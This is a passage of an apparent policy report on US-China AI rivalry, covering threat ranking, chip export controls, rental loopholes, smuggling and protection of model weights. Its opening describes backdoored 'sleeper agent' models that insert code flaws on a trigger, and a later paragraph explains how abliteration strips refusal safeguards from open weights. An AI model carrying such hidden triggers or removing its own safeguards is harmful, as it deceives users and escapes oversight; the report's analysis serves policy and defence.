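Hidden behaviour is the hardest risk to test for. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A Chinese developer could in principle do the same with a trigger that testers would never think to try. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have done so, and one that got caught would lose its foreign customers.

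According to Remler, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike found similar-looking behavior in DeepSeek's R1, which became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned topics the Party considers sensitive. This may be an accidental effect of training the model to avoid those topics. Accidental flaws would leave a programmer who used the code just as exposed as deliberate ones, but reviewing and testing the code would catch many of either kind.

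Political slant in a Chinese model makes little difference when the model summarises complaints about holiday rentals, but it could do real harm in a search engine or a school, where readers may not know which model wrote the answer. Remler notes that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found DeepSeek's R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states, so the problem extends beyond questions about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. Users can correct some of the slant. The American company Perplexity, for example, retrained R1 in 2025 to answer questions that DeepSeek had trained it to avoid.

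### Misuse that doesn't depend on Beijing

Criminals can misuse a Chinese open-weight model even if its developer and the Chinese government oppose it. In what may be an early example, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the hackers used a Chinese-made security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model.

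Removing a model's safeguards takes little skill. In one method, called abliteration, the user compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it accepts, then edits the weights to delete the pattern associated with refusing. The House committees put the computing cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars. A developer can make its model refuse more often, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.2, but this protects the public only from people who don't change the weights.

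The models available for misuse are also improving quickly. In July, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, so it could already take over a small, poorly defended network once someone had given it access. Unlike most real companies, the simulated one had no staff or software actively defending its network. By December, K3's successor performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, according to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

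American open-weight models such as gpt-oss and Amazon's Ergo share this problem. If an American developer matched the best Chinese open-weight model, American companies would have less reason to rely on China, but hackers would have another capable model to choose from. AISI also says publishing weights has benefits, including private hosting and some kinds of safety research.

An American ban on Chinese models would not reduce this danger much. Airbnb would comply with it, but a hacker who already had the weights could ignore it.

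## Ranking the threats

Officials need to rank threats by how much harm they can prevent with the money and staff they have. This order may be very different from ranking threats by how alarming they are, because a large danger that policy can barely reduce may deserve less attention than a smaller one that a cheap measure would mostly remove.

### A ranking procedure

Anyone comparing policies can ask the same six questions about each:

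1. How likely is the harm over a stated period, such as the next five years?
2. How large would the loss be?
3. How soon could it happen, and how long would the defence take to build?
4. What share of the loss would the policy avert?
5. What would the policy cost, including staff time, lost trade and any hostile reaction?
6. Would it still help if AGI came in two years, or not for thirty?

Officials can estimate the expected benefit of a defence by multiplying the likelihood of the threat, the loss it would cause and the share of that loss the defence would avert. They can then compare this benefit with the cost. Which defences have to be started now depends on how far away the threat is and how long the defence takes to build. If a threat is five years away, work on a defence that takes four years must begin within a year, but work on one that takes six months can wait.

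The last question is easiest to answer for cybercrime. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts to predict the losses that cybercrime victims will report to the FBI. For 2031, the median expert predicted $46 billion if AI progress is slow until 2030 and $70 billion if it is rapid. A policy that prevented a tenth of those losses would save $4.6 billion or $7 billion that year, so it would be worth spending $4 billion on it in either case. The figures cover criminals of every nationality, so they don't measure how much damage China does.

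### Present threats or the AGI lead

The case for starting with present threats is that officials can observe them and check whether a defence works. They can count the hackers they remove from a power company's network, but can't measure how much a policy has reduced the chance of China dominating the world.

This ordering also fits China's apparent strategy. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart 2025) points out that the official message of an April 2025 Politburo study session was to keep AI "application-oriented". If Beijing expects to gain mainly by putting AI to use, a better American model won't by itself take those gains away. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (McDonald) likewise argues that the ability to deploy AI at scale matters far more than having the best model.

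*The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, compares the US-China AI competition to a marathon and warns against neglecting adoption while pursuing AGI. Part of its case was the claim that the best models still reasoned shallowly, and that claim is out of date. The point about adoption doesn't depend on it, because a hospital or an army has to change how it works before even a very capable model is much use.

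People who put the lead in AGI first think it would settle most of the other questions. Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during economic upheaval from AI. It calls intelligence the most important because better models also attract more users. Another argument is that a country can recover from a blackout or a stolen database, but perhaps not from a rival's decisive strategic advantage.

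That argument is serious, but it doesn't show that a lead would settle everything else. AGI would do little to stop missiles in the first weeks of a war, and Anthropic itself accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin warns that a strategy of maximum acceleration at home and maximum denial to Beijing could be far worse than the threat it is meant to address.

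### Kahl and Mitre's five races

Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, and Jim Mitre of RAND reject the choice between AGI and everything else. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describe five races, each with its own problems:

| Race | American weakness | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| To innovate | A narrow lead that copying and theft can erode | Chip controls, secure laboratories, more energy and talent |
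| To use AI in national security | Slow buying, and no early access to new models | Joint development with AI companies |
| To use AI in the economy | Fewer industrial robots than China, and a risk of mass unemployment | Tax credits for industrial AI, and retraining |
| To supply the world's AI | Investors favour rich countries | Public finance for projects in poorer countries |
| To the bottom, which both should avoid | Pressure to cut corners on safety | Crisis exercises and narrow cooperation with China |

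They think the United States may be narrowly ahead in the first race, but that its position is more precarious in the other four. The list is useful because success in one race can hide failure in another. For example, the United States could have the world's best model while the Pentagon was still waiting for permission to install the previous one.

Some of their evidence is weaker than their framework. They believe China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry gives it a structural advantage in turning commercial technology into weapons, but nobody has shown that the PLA adopts AI faster. The table also doesn't rank the five races, so an official with another billion dollars can't tell from it whether to spend the money on robots or on laboratory security. Moving faster in the first four races also makes it harder to avoid the fifth, the race to the bottom.

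### Dangers that threaten both countries

Some of the worst outcomes don't require any hostile act by China. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, warns that terrorists could use AI to design a biological weapon, military systems could start a war by accident, and a misaligned AI could act against people in both countries. He still wants the United States to compete hard while it talks to Beijing about these dangers.

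Others would rank the dangers both countries share above their rivalry. By the count on its website, 1,386 employees of AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks Washington to support international tools for slowing automated AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

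The Forecasting Research Institute supplies rough numbers for this view. Its median expert saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about one in six by then.

The experts also estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. They put it at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. A tenth of the American population is about 34 million people, so if the catastrophe hit all countries equally, a 1% chance means at least 340,000 expected American deaths, and few other threats come close to that number.

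A policy may do little to reduce even a large expected loss. Washington can't control Chinese developers, and an agreement with Beijing might fail, but the US can do more about ordinary disasters. The forecasters most often expected a major harm event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and stronger infrastructure would help against both, whoever was at fault.

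### A worked comparison

An invented example shows how much the choice between countering present threats and protecting the AGI lead depends on assumptions. Suppose Washington can afford only one of two equally expensive policies. Policy A protects the American lead. It helps only if AGI proves decisive, which has probability p, and in that case it averts 2% of a loss of 1,000. The 1,000 already accounts for the chance that the United States reaches AGI first without the policy. Policy B defends networks against hackers and averts 30% of an expected cyber loss of 20.

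Benefit of A = p × 0.02 × 1,000 = 20p

Benefit of B = 0.30 × 20 = 6

A is therefore better only if p is greater than 0.3. Changing one assumption at a time gives other thresholds:

| Change to the example | Benefit of A | Benefit of B | A is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20p | 6 | 0.30 |
| A averts 1% | 10p | 6 | 0.60 |
| A averts 0.5% | 5p | 6 | Never better |
| The AGI loss is 10,000 | 200p | 6 | 0.03 |
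| The expected cyber loss is 40 | 20p | 12 | 0.60 |
| B averts 10% | 20p | 2 | 0.10 |

Doubling or halving any input moves the threshold by a factor of two, so the inputs with the widest range of plausible values affect the answer most. Officials can estimate cyber losses from past attacks and test policy B on a few networks, so their estimates might be wrong by a factor of two or three. The loss from a decisive Chinese advantage could be 1,000 or 10,000, and no evidence rules out either.

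The 2% is just as uncertain, although people argue about it much less. Supporters of policy A can make almost any version of it look worthwhile by describing Chinese domination in worse terms. They should also have to explain how A would avert even 2% of the loss, for instance by showing how many months it would add to the American lead and what the US would do with that time.

### What forecasts can say about p

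No survey directly measures p, which combines the chance that AGI arrives within the chosen period with the chance that being first then proves decisive. The 2026 forecasts cover only the arrival of AGI.

The distant end of the range comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), also by the Forecasting Research Institute. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts put the chance of it happening by 2050 at 50% and by 2039 at 25%, which implies overall chances of about 40% and 20%.

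At the near end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Dividing the original threshold of 0.3 by each forecast shows how likely AGI would have to be to prove decisive for policy A to win:

| Forecast | Chance of AGI | Chance of being decisive that A needs |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts, by 2039 | 20% | Impossible, as it would exceed 100% |
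| Institute's experts, by 2050 | 40% | 75% |
| Lifland and colleagues, before 2028, low end | 35% | 86% |
| Lifland and colleagues, before 2028, high end | 65% | 46% |

So even very short timelines aren't enough to decide in favour of A. The table also overstates the case for A over the longer periods, because it keeps the cyber loss at 20 when real losses would accumulate every year. But the size of the AGI loss matters more here than the date of AGI. If that loss is 10,000, A needs only a 15% chance of being decisive, even on the 2039 forecast.

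The closest thing to a survey on decisiveness offers little support for a high figure. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, asked foreign policy experts how widely the ability to build frontier AI would spread by 2035. Of them, 54% expected dozens of states and other actors to have it, while 46% expected only two or three. Two or three actors could easily include both the United States and China, so even the 46% weren't predicting that one country would dominate.

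Forecasters' track records are a reason to give the nearer dates more weight. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In late 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054, but OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one in September 2026.

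Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have had little effect on output and employment by now. Their mistakes about mathematics therefore don't prove that they are equally wrong about when AI will outperform people in every office job.

Forecasts of AGI also change quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. They made their November forecast mainly in response to evidence that AI had already sped up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of that speedup was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. A five-year budget that makes sense only under this month's forecast is therefore unwise.

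### Measures that pay under both views

Officials can avoid much of the argument about p by starting with measures that help whatever its value. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who previously built AI systems for the government, offer a way to find such measures. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds. They advise officials to plan for the most likely world, then check which policies also work in the others, which could be reversed, and which would do damage if officials guessed wrong.

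| Measure | If being first to AGI is decisive | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Stops China from stealing the lead | Keeps dangerous hacking tools from spies and criminals for longer |
| Hardening infrastructure | Protects the country during a dangerous period | Prevents sabotage and ordinary crime |
| Restricting chips | Lengthens the lead | Slows some military and hacking uses, at a cost in sales |
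| A crash programme for AGI | May secure the lead, but may also provoke Beijing | Mostly wastes money |
| Financing American AI in poorer countries | Helps only a little | Wins customers and influence |

Securing model weights should come before any attempt to race. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trained an AI that could replace its human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights too. China would then share a lead that the United States had paid for. Securing weights is less valuable if rivals can soon build equally good models. Sullivan and Feldman think secrecy would bring little benefit if AI progress levels off and copying is easy.

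Hardening infrastructure becomes more valuable as capable models spread. It is still useful if AI progress stalls, because hackers are already inside American networks.

People with very different expectations about AI can support the same policies. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is a joint article by forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade and two researchers who expect gradual change. They all support more transparency from developers, independent audits, and keeping AI from running critical systems on its own. In Europe, CFG's *AI preparedness* proposed twenty policies because each did well in all five futures it considered.

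Choosing a measure because it helps a little in every scenario can mean passing over one that would prevent disaster in a single scenario, which is why Sullivan and Feldman also tell officials to prepare for worst cases they think unlikely.

### How a ranking goes wrong

A single score makes unlike harms look comparable. The cybercrime survey defines a major harm event as one that causes either 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. American regulators typically value preventing one death at about $13 million, so 50 deaths come to $650 million, less than 1% of the financial threshold. The definition works for a forecasting question, but an official who treated all such events as equal would badly misjudge what to spend on preventing each. The loss of political freedom is even harder to price. Listing deaths, money, military risk and freedom separately is better, because anyone who trades one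 for another then has to say so.

Leaving out China's response can reverse the result. In the worked example, suppose policy A frightens Beijing into racing harder, which raises the AGI loss from 1,000 to 1,030. Policy A then averts 2% of 1,030, leaving a loss of about 1,009, which is worse than doing nothing. An increase of just over 2% cancels the whole benefit, whatever the value of p. But some responses work in America's favour. Better defences, for example, might persuade Beijing that a cyberattack isn't worth attempting.

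People can also choose an AGI timeline to suit a policy they already support. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". AGI dates can also be used to win support for a policy. People have a reason to say that AGI is two years away if they want a crash programme, or that it is distant if they want to sell chips to China.

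Officials can catch themselves fitting a forecast to a policy they already favor if they write down when they expect AGI before comparing policies, then use that forecast for all of them. If AGI is close enough to justify emergency spending, it is also close enough to justify urgent work on keeping it under control. An adviser who accepts only one of those conclusions probably chose the policy first.

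### An ordering for the next few years

The evidence on each threat supports a rough order, from the one that most deserves the next dollar to the one that least does. The likelihoods cover five years, and most are judgments rather than measurements:

| Threat | Likelihood | Possible loss to Americans | What US policy can avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hacking of infrastructure | Access is certain, sabotage unlikely outside a crisis | Very large in a war | Much |
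| Theft of model weights | Unknown | Moderate now, enormous if AGI is decisive | Much, if companies act before a theft |
| AI accidents and misuse by others | About one in six for a major event somewhere | Large, possibly catastrophic | Some alone, more with China |
| AI-assisted attack on Taiwan | Low | Very large | Little through AI policy, more through ordinary defence |
| Influence campaigns and reliance on Chinese models | Already happening | Small so far | Some, often cheaply |
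| Surveillance exports | Already happening | Small, though serious for people abroad | Little |

Taiwan ranks fourth only because most of what would help there is missiles, dispersed bases and decoys, which the Pentagon needs whatever happens in AI. It would rank much higher in a list of priorities for all defence spending.

The table has no row for China reaching AGI first, because that threat could rank at the top or near the bottom depending on p and the size of the loss. Securing weights already addresses the part of this threat that officials can most clearly act on. Evidence of a Chinese crash programme for AGI would justify spending much more on the American lead. So would a convincing account of how that lead would stop China from catching up.

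## Choosing measures on chips, models and defence

Washington relies mainly on chip controls to stay ahead of China in AI. The controls make it harder to train Chinese models, but they don't stop hackers already inside American water plants or protect American models from theft. Officials therefore need separate measures for chips, models and defence, and a way to tell when each has stopped working.

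### Four years of chip controls

The Commerce Department requires exporters to get a licence before sending China chips above a certain performance level. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Nvidia can't avoid them by shipping from Taiwan. They are meant to slow the development of frontier models that could help the PLA and China's hackers.

Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just under the limits. After the first controls, it sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but almost the same processing power as the banned versions. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 237,500 of them in a year, before the Commerce Department banned them too. The next design, the H20, had far less processing power, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models, and China bought about 1.5 million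 of them.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Bans the A800 and H800 | Nvidia sells the H20 |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Huawei draws on stockpiled foreign memory |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Smugglers reportedly move over $1 billion of chips in about three months |
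| July 2025 | Allows the H20 again | Beijing restricts imports of it |
| January 2026 | Considers H200 sales case by case | Beijing blocks most imports |

The largest reversal was the H200 decision, which President Trump announced in December 2025. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put it into effect a month later with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule caps sales to China at half of sales to American customers, or about 890,000 chips according to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that a million chips would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China could make for itself that year.

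Beijing let very few H200s into China. AI Central reports that Chinese customs agents were ordered to block the chips, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from the sales. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, which is less than 5% of the cap.

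### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent abroad the chips it couldn't buy. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Suppliers needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May, but the subsidiary could rent them from somebody else. BIS began mapping these rentals after Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026).

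The new rule took effect on 19 November. It regulates the chips inside a data centre, which lets BIS keep most of its old position on cloud services. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies that are based, or have a parent based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide and can cover chips already abroad if their use changes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the fullest account.

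"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold is equal to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is too few chips to train a leading model quickly. At 40% of their peak speed, they would take about 15 months to complete a training run as large as Cunningham estimates for Kimi K3.

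The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work as one. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s at each of 50 unconnected sites, 35,000 in total. It couldn't easily use them for one large training run, but it could serve customers and run small experiments. BIS will have to find out which sites are really separate.

Data centres that were already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat will matter much more to a cloud company that needs Nvidia's next chips than to one that already has all the chips it wants.

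The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Sales to American-owned buyers there are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

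Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, which spares companies such as ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. But the same chips can switch from recommending videos to training a language model on the same day, and nobody outside the data centre would know. BIS should therefore require data centre operators to keep records of what the chips are used for.

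The rule's effect will depend heavily on how many licences the government grants. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, so BIS staff must now interpret a text they did not write. A later administration could also withdraw the rule. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and a law would be harder to undo.

### What Megaspeed revealed about enforcement

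Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips in South-East Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and American officials suspect that some of the hardware ended up in China.

Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 chips but couldn't find the other 50,000. Grunewald reports that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having any of Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but hasn't said how many it found there. The missing chips are grounds for suspicion but don't prove smuggling, which Megaspeed categorically denies.

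The investigation was slow. According to an official timeline in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Commerce opened it in 2024 and requested Nvidia's records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal inquiry. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had acted too late.

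Even perfect enforcement would have missed much of the problem. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia found were generally legal for Chinese companies to rent at the time, and they outnumbered the ones it couldn't find. The November rule addresses the rentals. To address smuggling, BIS needs a way to check where chips are without relying on the company that sold them. A Senate bill would require Commerce to track them.

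BIS could also catch suspicious orders before they ship. In another smuggling case, a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion in servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. Those servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. An exporter that asked where the electricity would come from would have noticed the mismatch. Universities deserve attention too, because *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identifies purchases by Chinese universities as one likely route for restricted chips.

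Trade records can reveal smuggling after the fact. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Black-market prices also help, because a surge suggests that the controls are making chips scarce, and a sudden fall would suggest that smugglers had found a new route. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million on the black market.

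### Adding up China's access to American chips

ChinaTalk's estimates make it possible to add up Chinese access by route, in H100-equivalents. Most of the figures run to about the end of 2025. The low and high columns are the ends of 90% ranges, except for rental, where ChinaTalk doesn't give a confidence level:

| Route | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchase | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 |
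| Smuggling | 194,000 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 |
| Overseas rental | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
| **All American chips** | **1,189,000** | **1,938,000** | **3,715,000** |
| Chinese-made chips | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |

On the middle figures, American chips made up 68% of China's total of about 2.8 million, and China got more of them through rental than through legal purchase and smuggling combined. The true total for American chips is probably well inside the range shown, because the figures for all three routes are unlikely to be at the low end together or at the high end together.

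The amount of smuggling is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts it at 660,000, partly by assuming that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the chips that leave legal channels. If they had found four-fifths, its estimate would be much smaller. Using Epoch AI's figure would raise the American share only slightly, to 70%.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems to overstate the problem. A training run takes place inside the data centre, so engineers can start it from Beijing and download the finished model weeks later.

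The rented share is also growing. According to an October 2026 IFP study that ServerNews describes, China's total will rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027, and overseas rental will rise from 1 million to 2.8 million. If the November rule held rental at 1 million and Chinese companies found no substitute, the 2027 total would be 7 million, about 20% lower. Smuggling would replace some of the lost rental, so 20% is probably close to the most the rule can achieve by stopping growth. Removing existing rentals too would cut the 2027 total by 32%.

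### Do the controls slow China or make it self-sufficient?

Amodei wants tighter controls to lengthen the lead he thinks would let democracies slow down safely. Tarun Chhabra, who runs Anthropic's national security work, made the detailed case for them to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor Washington can control. He said the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American companies' output was probably about a hundred times larger.

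Selling chips to China could shrink that advantage quickly. IFP estimated that if Washington banned all AI chip exports to China and stopped smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. Approving sales of just one chip, Nvidia's cut-down B30A, would reduce that to less than four times.

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, argued the opposite in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025). He says the controls have given China a powerful reason to rebuild its whole chip industry, so the shortage will ease as domestic production grows. Meanwhile, he argues, the controls cost American and allied companies sales that would have paid for research. He puts the total cost of the disruption at hundreds of billions of dollars. He also says the controls obstruct cooperation on AI safety, and warns that Beijing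 might act against Taiwan if it thought chips made there were about to give America AGI.

Events since then support parts of both arguments. China's chip industry is growing. AI Central reports that SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, planned to double production of 7-nanometre chips in 2026. Huawei has brought its next training chip forward by nine months, to early 2027. But Huawei is still short of memory, and even if Chinese factories expand quickly, they can fall further behind if Nvidia grows faster.

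The two sides disagree about what China would have done without the controls. Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips, so it already wanted self-sufficiency. The controls still helped Huawei by forcing Chinese AI companies, many of which preferred Nvidia, to become its customers. Renewed American sales might once have won them back, but that is much less likely now because Beijing blocked the H200 to keep those customers for Chinese chipmakers.

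PLA units have asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models, so Triolo's claim that China's leading AI companies have little or no connection with its military is now harder to defend. He is more convincing about the cloud, arguing that no military organisation would send its secrets to a data centre in Malaysia. But a civilian company can train a model there and publish it, and the PLA can then run it in China, so the November rule may still slow the PLA indirectly.

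His strongest evidence is the quality of Chinese models. IFP's own study finds that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training, yet its models lead by only about six and a half months. Chhabra responds by asking where China would be without the controls. Nobody can observe that, but the lead would almost certainly be shorter, because Chinese companies still rent and smuggle American chips at high prices even though they could use Huawei's.

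Export controls probably reduce China's computing power in the 2020s but may leave it with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. That is a good exchange for people who expect AGI soon, but a doubtful one for others. Controls on chipmaking tools and memory are the best choice for people who are unsure. A smuggler can hide a few hundred chips in a warehouse, but, as Chhabra points out, a complete set of factory equipment is exceptionally hard for China to replace. The tools also need foreign parts and engineers to keep them running. Allied companies still sell and service some of this equipment, so the controls will have gaps until the Netherlands and Japan match American rules.

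### How Beijing can respond

Beijing's most effective response is to withhold rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and hard drives. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, and some carmakers had to stop production lines within weeks.

In October 2025 Beijing went further and copied the American method of controlling foreign products. Its new rules required a licence for some goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, with case-by-case review for advanced chips. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and Washington suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies' subsidiaries.

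The threat of a rare earth cutoff can therefore weaken chip controls even while China is still selling rare earths. In November 2026, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If the United States chooses which smugglers to pursue based on fear of retaliation, the controls are weaker than the written rules suggest.

The Pentagon has started to reduce this dependence. In 2025 it bought a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price. But new refineries and magnet factories take years to build, so officials should treat them as part of chip policy and start early.

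China's other response was a proposal by its commerce ministry on 16 October 2026 to control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. According to ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

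The ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export, and the exemptions suggest Beijing still wants foreigners to use Chinese models. But the draft would give Beijing a legal way to hold back a model it considered too valuable or too dangerous. It could also make it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power overseas, since a company running a restricted model in Malaysia might need Beijing's permission as well as a licensed data centre.

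### Protecting American models

A good security standard for model weights should state which attackers it can stop. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states. It concludes that no company could reach the highest level without help from the national security community. Congress could require that help and set the level each company must reach according to how dangerous its models are.

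One of the cheapest protections is a limit on how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A thief could copy it in under 40 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second. At one megabyte per second, copying would take more than a month, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit would hardly affect customers, because text answers are tiny compared with the weights. Anthropic announced such limits in 2025. They don't help against an insider who carries the weights out on a disk.

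The Biden administration also tried to control model weights through export law. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed it. The removal makes little difference to theft, but Washington has lost a way to stop an American company from storing its best model in a poorly guarded foreign data centre.

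Because a real theft might go unnoticed, a company should pay outside experts to attempt one and report to the government how far they got.

Distillation needs a different approach because the copying looks like ordinary use. In the campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026, 24,000 accounts produced 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could send. Developers have to look for similarities among accounts, such as shared payment details or the same unusual questions, and it helps to share what they find with competitors. Congress could make clear that sharing such information doesn't break antitrust law.

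Anthropic has barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using Claude since September 2025, wherever they are based, and Chhabra wants Washington to consider a similar restriction for all American frontier models. A common rule makes sense because a company blocked from copying one model can move to a less protected one, as Zhipu did. The rule would also hurt honest Chinese-owned businesses, and resellers with false identities would still get through. The checks aren't working if Chinese developers' accounts keep reappearing within hours of each new American release.

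Restrictions on Chinese models in government are simpler. Texas banned DeepSeek from state-government devices in January 2025, and other states followed. Such bans keep officials' questions away from Chinese servers and disrupt little work, since agencies have plenty of alternatives. They can fail when an agency buys an American product built on a Chinese model, as customers of Cursor unknowingly did. Agencies should therefore require suppliers to name the underlying model, and should test a sample of products to check.

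### Limiting the damage from attacks

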